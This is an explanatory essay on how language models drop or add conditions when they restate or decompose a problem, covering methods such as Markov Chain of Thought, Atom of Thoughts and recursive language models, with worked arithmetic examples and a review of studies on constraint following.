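# How language models lose information when they reduce a problem to a simpler one, and how the loss is detected

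## What does it mean to reduce a problem, and what can be lost?

A large language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, predicting each from the text before it. It usually does better on hard questions if it writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before answering. At first users had to ask for these steps, for example by telling the model to think step by step. Since 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, developers have also trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought unprompted.

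A reduction is a common reasoning step that replaces the original problem, as the user or a benchmark states it, with a simpler reduced problem whose answer should yield the original answer. Decomposition is a related step that splits a problem into several sub-problems and combines their answers. If either step leaves out a condition of the original problem, the model may do all the remaining work correctly and still give a wrong answer.

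Restatement comes early in a chain of reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable reasoning model with public chains. They labelled 400 chains, 100 from each of four tasks, using another model whose labels they checked by hand. The chains typically open with a stage in which the model reformulates the problem, often ending in a phrase such as "I need to find". This stage was about the same length in all four tasks. In the next stage, usually the longest, the model splits the problem into sub-problems and reaches an interim answer, which it reconsiders in later cycles. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) grouped a smaller reasoning model's sentences by the model's internal activity and found a compatible result, with "Problem Restatement" as one of five groups.

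### Answer equivalence

Mathematicians reduced problems to simpler ones long before computers did. In *How to Solve It*, Polya (1957) advises readers who are stuck to look for a more accessible related problem. One of his examples is the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. Writing y for x² turns it into y² − 13y + 36 = 0, a quadratic with the solutions 4 and 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3. Polya calls two problems equivalent if the solution of each involves the solution of the other.

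Complexity theory has an exact definition of reduction for yes/no problems. *The Karp Dataset* (DiCicco, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from one problem to another such that the original answer is "yes" if and only if the reduced answer is "yes". Showing that a mapping meets this definition takes two proofs, one that a "yes" to the original always gives a "yes" to the reduced problem, and one that a "yes" to the reduced problem always means the original answer was "yes".

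When the answer is a number, the original and reduced problems can have different answers, but a fixed rule must turn the answer to the reduced problem into the answer to the original. In Polya's equation, the rule is to take both square roots of each y. A reduction has answer equivalence if applying the rule to the correct answer to the reduced problem always gives the correct answer to the original.

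Suppose the problem is to find the largest integer n up to 100 that is divisible by 6 but not by 4. Every multiple of 6 has the form n = 6m for a whole number m, and m can be at most 16 because 6 × 16 = 96 and 6 × 17 = 102. Since 6m is divisible by 4 exactly when m is even, the reduced problem is to find the largest odd m up to 16. That is 15, and the rule "multiply by 6" gives n = 90.

Two small changes to the reduced problem break it, though one of them does no harm if the bound happens to be 95.

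| Reduced problem | Bound 100 (m up to 16) | Bound 95 (m up to 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest odd m (faithful) | 15, giving 90 | 15, giving 90 |
| Largest m ("odd" dropped) | 16, giving 96: wrong | 15, giving 90: right |
| Largest odd m that is prime (assumption added) | 13, giving 78: wrong | 13, giving 78: wrong |

When the bound is 95, the requirement that m be odd is a slack constraint, meaning that it does not affect the answer in this instance. A model can therefore drop it, and nobody comparing final answers will notice. The requirement is slack for bounds from 90 to 95, but dropping it gives a wrong answer for bounds from 96 to 101. The pattern keeps alternating in blocks of six, so a check at one randomly chosen bound would miss the error about half the time. Added assumptions can go unnoticed in the same way. For any bound from 78 to 89, the largest admissible m is 13, which is prime,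 so wrongly assuming that m must be prime does not change the answer.

Slack differs from what Polya calls redundancy, where a condition contains superfluous parts. If the problem also required n to be even, that requirement would be redundant at every bound, because all multiples of 6 are even. It could be dropped safely, whereas dropping a slack constraint leaves the answer unchanged only by luck.

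### How much a reduction may discard

A reduction can lose information and still be a good one. The online essay *What is Abstraction?* describes abstraction in mathematics and programming as discarding as much as possible while keeping what is needed for prediction. If someone tells a friend that they are going to play tennis, the friend learns nothing about the racket or the court but can still predict a lot.

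The information a reduction must keep depends on the question. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) defines a representation as faithful for a given set of questions if the representation still determines the answer to each. A one-line summary saying that an insurer's losses developed badly is faithful for the question of whether they did, but useless for any question about the amounts.

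By that standard, "find the largest odd m up to 16" is an excellent reduction, though it loses a lot of information. You can't recover the original bound from it, since any bound from 96 to 101 gives the same reduced problem. This loss is harmless because the answer is 90 for all six bounds.

### The collision argument

A reduction causes errors when it merges problems whose answers differ. Suppose one problem asks for the largest integer up to 100 that is divisible by 6 but not by 4, which is 90, and another asks for the largest divisible by 6, which is 96. If a model writes the integer as 6m and habitually drops the first problem's requirement that m be odd, both problems become "find the largest m up to 16". Someone who sees only the reduced problem can't tell which original it came from, so any single answer is wrong for at least one of the two.

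If two problems with different answers reduce to the same problem, a solver that sees only the reduced problem cannot reliably answer both, however able it is. Guessing at random does not help either. If the solver is right about the first problem with probability p, it is right about the second with probability at most 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the pair is at most one half.

The argument assumes that the solver sees only the reduced problem. A model that still has the original prompt can restore the missing condition, though it may not do so in practice. Markov Chain of Thought is a method in which later steps see only the reduced problem, so they can't go back to the original to restore the condition.

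The data processing inequality in information theory is a general form of this result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. A message M computed from the full context C cannot hold more information about the correct answer Y than C does, or I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). The message may still be the better input in practice because, as *PACE* (2026) points out, the comparison assumes a model that reasons as well over a long context as over a short one.

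### Four ways to lose the answer

A **dropped condition** is a requirement of the original problem that is missing from the reduced one, which then allows too many answers. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) manually reviewed 583 problems that Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 Meta model, had got wrong. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of secondary-school to early undergraduate mathematics. In 53 of them, the model had ignored a condition in the problem statement.

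*When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 30 short trap questions about logic and circuits. One question concerned the equation F = (not F) or A, in which each letter is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Setting F = 0 makes the right-hand side 1, a contradiction. Setting F = 1 makes the right-hand side equal to A, so the equation has a solution only if A = 1. Two of the models answered correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered that F = 1 always, omitting the condition that A = 1. Because the benchmark has only 30 questions and they were designed to trip models up, it illustrates the errors well but does not show how common they are.

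An **added assumption** is a requirement that the reduced problem contains and the original lacks, and it excludes valid cases. Yoshida and colleagues counted 31 problems in which Llama had added a condition. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce a reasoning chain in which DeepSeek-R1 did something similar. The problem asks in how many ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as one block and multiplied 120 arrangements of the table by 6 orders within the block to get 720, the correct answer. It then fixed Pierre's seat, placed Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and got 240. That count covers only the seatings with Pierre in the middle, which the problem does not require. R1 then switched between the two answers many times.

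A reduction can keep all the conditions but change the question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) illustrates its category of comprehension errors with a model that computes an area when the question asks for a perimeter. In the divisible-by-6 problem, a model might count the qualifying integers (there are 8) instead of finding the largest, or it might report 15, the answer to the reduced problem, without multiplying by 6.

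**Lost dependence between parts.** This loss occurs in decomposition. Suppose a model splits the running example in two and looks for the largest integer up to 100 that is divisible by 6, then for the largest that is not divisible by 4. The answers, 96 and 99, are both correct, but the collision argument shows that no way of combining them can reliably solve the original problem. If "not by 4" is changed to "not by 5", the sub-answers are still 96 and 99, but the correct overall answer changes from 90 to 96. The split drops the requirement that the same integer meet both conditions. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) calls what is lost synergistic information, meaning information about the answer that two reasoning steps provide together but neither provides alone.

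These classes overlap. The most frequent error in Yoshida and colleagues' count, with 77 cases, was using an inappropriate theorem, which includes applying a theorem whose prerequisites the problem does not meet. That could also count as an added assumption, since the model proceeds as if the prerequisites held. A single substitution can also introduce two errors. Replacing "odd" with "prime" excludes 9 and 15, which are valid values of m, and admits 2, which is not. Polya warns about this combination in chains of reductions, where narrowing a condition loses solutions, widening it lets in false ones, and someone who does both in succession may lose track of the original problem.

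### Finding an object and proving a claim

Whether dropping a condition or adding an assumption is more dangerous depends on the task. In a search for an object that meets certain conditions, dropping a condition is unsafe because the object found may not qualify. Adding an assumption is safer because any object found still meets all the original conditions, but the solver may miss some objects or wrongly conclude that none exists.

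A universal claim says that something holds in every case that meets certain conditions. These conditions are hypotheses, which a proof may use but does not have to. For example, one way to prove that every integer divisible by 6 and not by 4 is even is to drop the second condition and prove that every integer divisible by 6 is even. This claim is stronger, so it implies the original. Dropping a hypothesis cannot lead to a valid proof of a false claim, but the stronger claim may itself be false, in which case the attempt fails and leaves the original undecided.

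Adding a hypothesis can make a reduction unsafe, because a proof of the reduced claim may not prove the original. For example, a prover might be asked to show that every integer n divisible by 6 but not by 4 is a product of exactly three primes. If the prover writes n = 6m and assumes that m is prime, the proof is immediate, since n = 2 × 3 × m. But the original claim is false, since 90 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 5. Weakening the conclusion is unsafe for the same reason, because the prover ends up with a true statement that is weaker than the one required.

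Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), in *A theory of abstraction*, worked out this asymmetry for automated theorem provers. If a program deletes some of its axioms, the statements it starts from, anything it can still prove was provable before. If it adds axioms, anything it still can't prove was unprovable before. Mappings that preserve provability in both directions would avoid the problem, but Giunchiglia and Walsh found such mappings too strong to simplify proofs, except in special cases.

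A question about a largest or smallest value combines both tasks. To show that 90 is the answer, one must show that 90 qualifies and that no integer from 91 to 100 does. Dropping "odd" lets in numbers that don't qualify and gives 96, which is too high. Assuming that m is prime rules out numbers that do qualify and gives 78, which is too low. The first error is easier to catch, because dividing 96 by 4 shows that it doesn't qualify. Since 78 meets every condition in the problem statement, catching the second error requires checking larger candidates.

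An unsafe reduction can still be a way to start on a problem. Most of the abstractions that Giunchiglia and Walsh surveyed did not guarantee that a statement provable in the simpler system was provable in the original. Programs used them to find the outline of a proof and then had to fill in the missing steps. Polya recommends keeping only part of the condition to see how far it determines the unknown, and then asks the solver, "Did you use the whole condition?"

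## What happens when later steps see only the reduced problem?

Early decomposition methods mostly kept the original problem in the model's context. In least-to-most prompting, introduced in 2022, a model breaks a problem into simpler subquestions and answers them in order, with the earlier questions and answers still in the prompt. Factored decomposition, introduced in 2023, answers each subquestion in a new call to the model that doesn't include the rest of the work. Whoever writes the subquestion, usually the model itself, must therefore include every relevant condition in it.

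Some bad subquestions are easy to spot in a fresh context. Take the earlier example of the largest integer up to 100 that is divisible by 6 but not by 4. If one subquestion is "Which of those is not divisible by 4?", a model that sees only this sentence can't tell what "those" refers to, and its response may well point this out. The subquestion "What is the largest multiple of 6 up to 100?" leaves out the condition about 4, but it makes sense by itself, so the model answers 96 with no sign of a problem.

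Later methods went further and threw away the original problem along with the work done so far. The main motive is to reduce computation. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Markovian Thinker* that if a model keeps all its earlier reasoning in view, computation grows with the square of the reasoning's length. They train models to continue from a state of constant size, which makes the growth linear. Teng, Shi and colleagues (2025) add a second motive in *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, which is that accumulated history can interfere with later reasoning.

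### Markov Chain of Thought

In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the present state. Markov Chain of Thought, a method from 2024, applies this idea to mathematics problems. The model derives one step by writing some text and a short Python program, then restates what is left of the problem as a new question. The system clears the context, and the model starts again from the new question alone.

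In the running example, the model might first derive that n = 6m and that m is at most 16, and then write the new question "Find 6 times the largest odd m up to 16". After the context is gone, the model would find m = 15 and answer 90.

The new question needs the words "6 times" because each question in Markov Chain of Thought must lead to the final answer by itself. If the model wrote only "Find the largest odd m up to 16", it would answer 15, and later steps would have no instruction to multiply by 6. The new question must therefore state both the remaining conditions and how to get back to the original answer. In least-to-most prompting, by contrast, a subquestion yields a partial answer, which a later step combines with others. In a proof assistant such as Lean, software works out what remains to be proved after each step, but in Markov Chain of Thought the language model writes the new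 question and can leave something out.

Teng and colleagues use probabilities to express the difference between an ordinary chain of thought and a Markov chain of questions. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model draws step Tᵢ from p(Tᵢ | T₀, …, Tᵢ₋₁, Q₀), where Q₀ is the original question. Every step is conditioned on Q₀, so the next step can still use a condition that the previous one overlooked. In a Markov chain of questions, the model draws Qᵢ₊₁ from p(Qᵢ₊₁ | Qᵢ). The original question influences the answer only through the chain of restatements, which is the situation the collision argument describes.

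Clearing the context appears to have saved computation without lowering average accuracy. With DeepSeekMath 7B, a small open model for mathematics, Markov Chain of Thought scored 78.8% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, against 77.3% for ordinary multi-step reasoning. On MATH it scored 55.8% against 54.9%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The restatements may still have lost information, because some problems may have become easier to solve after a restatement while others lost a condition, and the average would not show either effect. GSM8K problems also take few steps, so the model has few chances to lose anything.

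Losses should matter more in longer chains. If each restatement preserves the answer with probability 0.98, and the failures are independent, five restatements preserve it with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. The method's developers list error propagation as a limitation, because once an intermediate question is wrong, the steps after it inherit the error. They reply that the model can correct itself, because it runs its Python code and sees the interpreter's output. This helps if a program crashes or returns something absurd, but much less if a condition was dropped, since a program that finds the largest m up to 16 runs without error and prints 16.

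### Filtering the training questions by their answers

To learn to write these restatements, a model needs examples of good ones. Markov Chain of Thought selects examples using problems with known answers. It has a model sample several solutions for each candidate restatement and keeps the restatement if any of them reaches the known answer.

This filter removes many bad restatements with little work. In the running example, a solver given "Find 6 times the largest m up to 16" will nearly always return 96. The known answer is 90, so the filter discards the question.

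A lossy question can still pass the filter if one sample happens to be correct. Suppose the original problem asks for the two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and whose tens digit is twice its units digit, which is 63. A restatement that drops the second condition leaves nine candidates: 18, 27, 36, 45, 54, 63, 72, 81 and 90. If the solver picks among them at random, it picks 63 one time in nine. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%, with five samples and about 69% with ten, so the filter passes more lossy questions as the number of samples grows.

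Requiring most of the samples to be right would reject most lossy questions like this one, but it would also reject faithful questions that are hard. In this example, at least three of five random picks would hit 63 only about 1% of the time. But a faithful question may be so hard that the solver also gets it right one time in nine, and the stricter rule would then reject it 99% of the time. Because the hit rate is the same in both cases, no threshold on it can separate them. A lenient rule keeps more of the hard questions, which a model most needs to practise on, but it also keeps some lossy ones.

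Slack constraints are a worse problem because a stricter threshold doesn't filter out restatements that drop them. With a bound of 95 in the running example, a restatement that drops "odd" still leads every competent sample to the known answer. The restated question therefore enters the training data as an example of a good restatement, and the model learns that "odd" can be dropped. The harm appears later, when the trained model also drops "odd" with a bound of 100, where the word changes the answer.

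The filter also works only if the answer is known in advance. That is fine for building a training set from textbook problems, but a user's new question has no known answer to compare against. The trained model then restates the question, the context disappears, and nothing checks whether the restatement still matches the original.

### Atom of Thoughts

Teng and colleagues built a method that runs a check of this kind while solving a new problem. They require every intermediate question to be "answer-equivalent" to the original, which is the property a good reduction has. To achieve this, they use a dependency graph, a rewriting step and a comparison of answers.

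The model first solves the current question, then breaks its solution into sub-questions and lists which earlier sub-questions each one depends on. The sub-questions and their dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows from any sub-question never leads back to it. In the rewriting step, which Teng and colleagues call contraction, the model takes the answers to the sub-questions that don't depend on any others as known facts and turns the remaining sub-questions into one shorter question. It then discards the graph and can repeat the process.

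Their worked example is a geometry problem. Two different triangles ABC have AB = 10, AC = b > 10 and sin B = 3/5, and the question asks for the positive difference between the two lengths of BC. The model's solution has eight steps, which it groups into three sub-questions:

1. Find cos B from sin B. This depends on nothing else and gives 4/5 or −4/5.
2. Find the two possible lengths of BC, using the two values of cos B.
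3. Subtract one length from the other.

Contraction removes the first sub-question. The new question states that cos B can be 4/5 or −4/5, AB = 10 and AC = b > 10, and asks for the two lengths and their difference. It leaves out the value of sin B, but no later step uses that value. Solving the new question takes about five steps instead of eight.

The condition b > 10, however, is needed for the answer to be 16, so a contraction that left it out would change the problem. If a is the length of BC, the law of cosines gives b² = a² + 100 − 20a cos B. For cos B = 4/5 the solutions are a = 8 ± √(b² − 36), and for cos B = −4/5 they are a = −8 ± √(b² − 36). When b is greater than 10, the square root is greater than 8, so each value of cos B gives exactly one positive length and the difference is always 16. When b is 8, cos B = 4/5 gives two triangles, with BC about 13.3 and 2.7, and cos B = −4/5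 gives none, so the difference is about 10.6. A careless solver might still take one length from each value of cos B and report 16, and the final answer would then not reveal the loss.

The dependency graph does not prevent this loss. In the prompt for mathematics problems, Teng and colleagues define a dependency as information that a sub-question needs from earlier sub-questions and that does not come directly from the original question. The second sub-question needs the condition b > 10, but the graph has no arrow for it because it comes from the original question. The graph records only results that the model has derived, so the model has to carry over the original conditions itself when it writes the new question.

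The instructions for that step are also looser than the goal of answer equivalence. For mathematics, the prompt requires a simplified question that contains everything needed to solve it and takes fewer steps than the original. "Find 6 times the largest m up to 16" meets both requirements, because a solver needs no further information and dropping "odd" removes a step. The prompt for programming tasks is stricter, because the model must also rewrite the test cases so that their expected outputs stay exactly the same as in the original problem.

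The known facts in a reduced problem can also be wrong, because an oversight in one step can become an assumption in the next. Suppose the model had found only cos B = 4/5 in its first attempt. Contraction would state this as a given in the new question and leave out sin B = 3/5, so a later step could not discover the other possible value, −4/5.

### Comparing answers to decide when to stop

Teng and colleagues write that a chain of thought can recover from an early error because the earlier text is still there, but that their chain has no such fallback. Once a question has drifted from the original task, they warn, "subsequent reasoning becomes meaningless". To guard against this, they use a judge model. After each contraction, the system has three candidate answers, which come from solving the current question, the sub-questions in the graph, and the new, contracted question. The judge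 is given the original problem and picks the best answer to it. If it picks the answer to the contracted question, the chain may continue. Otherwise, the chain stops and returns the answer the judge picked.

This gives the judge the original problem at the step where it is most useful, so the collision argument does not apply to the judge. In the running example, a judge choosing between 90, 90 and 96 can divide 96 by 4 and reject it.

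Teng and colleagues go further and argue that the comparison enforces answer equivalence, because a question that is no longer equivalent to the original will not give a valid answer, so the judge cannot select it. That holds only if the judge recognises the right answer. If the contraction had instead assumed that m is prime, the candidates would be 90, 90 and 78. The judge can reject 78 only by comparing it with a larger valid answer, which is easy here because 90 is also a candidate. It would be harder if the three answers all differed and none were easy to verify. The comparison would not detect a slack constraint in any case, since all three answers agree.

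In the second round, the three candidate answers come from the first contracted question, its graph and the second contracted question, and none comes from solving the original question directly. If the judge accepted a lossy question in the first round, all three candidates derive from it. The judge can still object because it also sees the original question, but it may have no correct answer to choose.

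Using a model to evaluate the contractions, Teng and colleagues found that equivalence held in 99.2% of cases on MATH and in at least 99.3% on three other benchmarks. Judging by the procedure, I would not put much weight on these numbers as a measure of how often conditions are dropped.

The evaluating model received two consecutive questions with their solutions and checked whether the solutions still had the same goal. "Find 6 times the largest odd m" and "find 6 times the largest m" have much the same goal, so this check could easily accept the second as equivalent to the first.

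The judge accepted contractions less often than the evaluating model did. On MATH, it accepted the answer to the contracted question 92.5% of the time. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it did so 83.1% of the time, although the evaluating model had rated 99.7% of the contractions equivalent. Either the judge often rejected sound contractions, or the solver failed on them, or the evaluating model missed some losses. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

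Teng and colleagues also acknowledge that poor decompositions are frequent and that the method does not detect them, and they show two contractions that broke the question. This is compatible with the 99% figures, since a graph can have wrong or missing arrows and still lead to a usable question. But the high rates then depend on the model correcting the graph's errors as it rewrites the question.

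### How much the method gains, and from what

The method beat every alternative that Teng and colleagues tried, though its margins over the best one were small on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini is a small OpenAI model from 2024. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and the LongBench questions require facts from several passages of text.

| Model and benchmark | Chain of thought | Best other method | Atom of Thoughts |
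|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 78.3 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 90.9 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, LongBench | 57.6 | 61.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 78.3 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, LongBench | 55.1 | 58.7 | 67.9 |

Part of the gain over a single chain of thought probably comes from having several answers to choose from. Self-consistency, which samples several chains and takes the most common answer without reducing the problem, raised GPT-4o-mini from 78.3 to 81.8 on MATH, a gain of 3.5 points compared with 5.3 for Atom of Thoughts. On LongBench, self-consistency gained only 1 point, while Atom of Thoughts gained 10.9, so the reductions seem to account for more of the gain there. One likely reason is that these questions shorten naturally. Once a model knows who wrote a certain novel, it can replace "the author of the novel" with a name, and the novel no longer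 matters.

Teng and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them in turn. In one version, the model contracted its solution without first drawing a graph. In another, it still decomposed the solution but separated out only the first independent sub-question, with no further guidance from the graph. Both versions did worse than the full method, and the second did worst. Teng and colleagues conclude that partial structural cues can be worse than none. This is plausible for a reduction, because a model that relies on an incomplete list of dependencies may be less likely to look for the missing ones.

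Accuracy rose from 83.2% at depth 1 to 92.7% at depth 5, where depth is the number of rounds of contraction. The two percentages cover different problems, so the rise does not show that repeated reduction makes problems easier without losing anything. All 1,000 problems count at depth 1, but only the 207 whose chains got that far count at depth 5. About 192 of those 207 were right, and 832 of the 1,000 were already right at depth 1. Accuracy could therefore rise even if no answer changed, provided that chains tend to continue on problems the model can solve. That is likely, because the judge stops a chain when the contracted question gives a poor answer. A fair test would follow the same 207 problems from depth 1 to depth 5.

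Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, ran the method's official code on other models, and accuracy fell sharply. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.6% to 46.8%, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, fell from 94.2% to 56.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a fault in how the code sets the depth, so the results are weak evidence against the method itself.

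### Sending parts of a problem to separate calls

Other systems keep the original problem but hand parts of it to separate model calls, each of which sees only its part. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one for prompts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the prompt as a variable in a Python environment. The main model, called the root, initially sees only details such as the prompt's length and a short opening passage. It writes code to inspect parts of the prompt, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece. The code stores the results in other variables, which the root can combine with more code.

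Here the full prompt remains in the environment and the root can return to it at any time, whereas in Markov Chain of Thought, a condition left out of the new question is gone. Code can also copy a passage into a sub-call word for word, which avoids paraphrasing errors. But a sub-call, like a solver in factored decomposition, has to work without any condition that the root's code doesn't send it. The condition may not reach the root either if it is deep in a long prompt and the code never prints that part.

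One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, shows that a model can fail even when it sees the whole problem. Its questions require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, can read far more than that at once, but it scored 0.1 out of 100 when given the whole prompt. The recursive system, with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls, scored 58.0. With code but no sub-calls, the root scored 43.9. Splitting the problem helped because the code could label entries one at a time and then go through the pairs systematically, which kept the connections between the parts in variables.

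A system can also choose its splits so that fewer connections cross them. The ACONIC method splits tasks by their constraint structure, meaning which constraints involve which unknowns. For example, let x, y and z be whole numbers from 1 to 3 with x < y and y < z. The natural split puts x < y in one part and y < z in the other, with y in both. If the first part returns only one solution, say x = 1 and y = 3, no value of z works in the second part, and the system may wrongly conclude that the problem has no solution. If the first part returns every value of y it allows, 2 and 3, the second part can be solved with y = 2 and z = 3.

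The approach depends on a complete list of constraints. If the model overlooks one, the answer can be wrong even though the split respects all the others.

### Summaries of a long context

Agents (models that use tools to work through long tasks) often accumulate more history than fits in their context window. The usual remedy is compaction: once the history passes a certain length, a model summarizes it and the agent continues from the summary. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this assumes that some early details can safely be forgotten. But the model reduces the history before anyone knows which details later steps will need.

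Zhang and colleagues compared their recursive system with an agent that summarizes its context when the context is full. On OOLONG-Pairs, the recursive system scored 58.0 and the summarizing agent scored 0.1. This gap is weak evidence about what summaries lose, because GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with the whole prompt and no summary. The agent may never have needed to summarize anything, since the 32,000-token prompt fits easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens.

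BrowseComp-Plus is a better test. Each of its 150 questions comes with 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, and the answer depends on details from several of them. No agent can hold that much at once, so an agent that reads everything in order has to summarize. With GPT-5, the summarizing agent got 70.5% right and the recursive system 91.3%. Some of the gap may come from the much weaker GPT-5-nano writing the summaries, a substitution Zhang and colleagues made to save money and describe only for the GPT-5 runs. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, the gap was smaller, at 38.0% against 44.7%, or about ten questions.

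These scores count correct final answers, so they reflect errors in searching and reasoning as well as details lost in a summary. Isolating the lost details would take an experiment that plants a condition early in a long task, lets the agent summarize, and checks whether the summary keeps the condition and whether the final answer satisfies it. The condition would have to affect the correct answer, because otherwise the agent could forget it and still answer correctly.

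## Why do models drop conditions that are still in the prompt?

Models drop conditions even when the original problem is still in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 53 of the MATH problems that Yoshida and colleagues reviewed.

Researchers have proposed that models may drop conditions because the prompt contains too many to satisfy at once, because the model attends too little to a condition while it writes, or because it represents the condition internally but this has too little effect on the answer. The model may also repeat the solution to a similar, well-known problem, as the next section explains.

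The evidence for these explanations varies in strength. Researchers have evidence of a cause when they change one thing, such as the number of conditions or a value inside the model, and the answers change. Comparing successful answers with failed ones gives weaker evidence, because any difference could be a result of the failure, or of something else that also caused the failure.

### Too many conditions at once

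*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints. A task with four constraints might be to write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked every constraint, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

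On average, models satisfied a single constraint about 72.0% of the time, and each added constraint multiplied the rate for each one by about 0.922, which brings it to 41% with eight constraints. The share of responses that satisfied all the constraints fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, satisfied all of them more than half the time with up to six constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

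Vasileva found little sign that particular constraints interfere with each other. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of missing at least one constraint rises with the number of constraints. A model that meets each of six constraints 90% of the time, independently, meets all six only 53% of the time. Because the study varied the number of constraints while keeping their difficulty about the same, it is good evidence that a heavier load of constraints causes failures.

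Failed checks are weaker evidence that load makes models forget constraints, because a response can fail for other reasons. In one task, Claude 4.7 Opus had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted, counted and revised, but ended with 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words. The model was clearly still working to meet the condition, but it miscounted. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on solvable tasks were refusals. Some models also reached their output limit before finishing. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

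Vasileva had three models write a plan first, which had no consistent effect on how many constraints they could handle. Planning should have helped if forgetting were the main problem.

### Which constraints survive an impossible task

The study also includes 444 tasks that no response can satisfy, each with a proof of impossibility. Some contain a plain contradiction, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". Others are impossible only for certain values, such as requiring exactly three sentences whose first letters spell a five-letter word. Some tasks also include as many as six other constraints that cause no conflict. As expected, no response passed all the checks on any of these tasks.

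In 389 of the tasks, the model faced many constraints that could not all be met, and it dropped the hardest ones first. Across all the impossible tasks, 93% of responses obeyed a ban on one particular word, but only 3% met an exact word count. Vasileva attributes this to how much tracking a constraint needs. Avoiding one word is close to a single decision, while a word count depends on every word in the response. Constraints that need continuous tracking also fail fastest in solvable tasks as the load grows.

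The order in which constraints fail sometimes reversed when two of them directly conflicted. In one test, the model had to solve an ordering puzzle about animals without using the letter "r", but every animal had an "r" in its name (rabbit, raven, rooster). Ordering puzzles degrade quickly under load and letter bans hardly at all, yet 33% of responses kept the ordering and only 7% kept the ban. In another test, each sentence had to start with the last word of the previous one, but no word could appear twice. The linking rule was kept in 62% of responses and the ban on repetition in 2%.

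Vasileva suggests that models keep the harder constraint because they have already worked on it, something like a sunk cost. She also notes that each result is based on only three tasks.

A simpler explanation depends on how difficulty is measured. "Hard" here means that models quickly fail a constraint as others are added. When each constraint was the only one in the task, models satisfied the ordering puzzle 65% of the time and the letter ban 47%, and they satisfied the linking rule 86% of the time and the ban on repetition 47%. By that measure, models favored the easier constraint in both conflicts, so there was no reversal.

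Models broke the prohibition in both of these conflicts, but they don't always do so. When a task required numbers and also banned digits, 84 to 91% of responses obeyed the ban and almost none met the requirement.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following instructions throughout a long task. Twelve models worked on a simulated fault in a web application. In the second turn they received eight formatting rules, three about what every response must contain and five about what it must avoid. After 5 to 25 turns, they had to write a detailed incident report, which a program checked against the rules.

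The table shows how often four models followed two rules that Gamage rated as equally hard, with 30 reports behind each figure.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3, include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5, include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
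| Nemotron 120B, no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B, include incident number | 37% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B, include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral and Qwen clearly show the pattern in the title, Nemotron shows it only roughly, and Gemma does not show it at all. Gamage reports results for individual rules for only these four models.

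The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decline in compliance. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but all four models kept the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of reports at every depth. Qwen followed the requirement to end with a fixed tag at most 47% of the time at any depth. Bullet points suit long incident reports, so the ban on them may have been the hardest to keep because it went against the models' strongest habit.

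Gamage attributes the decay to attention, theorizing that the rules get a smaller share of it as the conversation grows. But the study did not measure attention, and Gamage leaves open the possibility that models imitate their own earlier responses. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a response that avoids bullet points gives it no such visible example, and a single response that uses them gives it a bad one.

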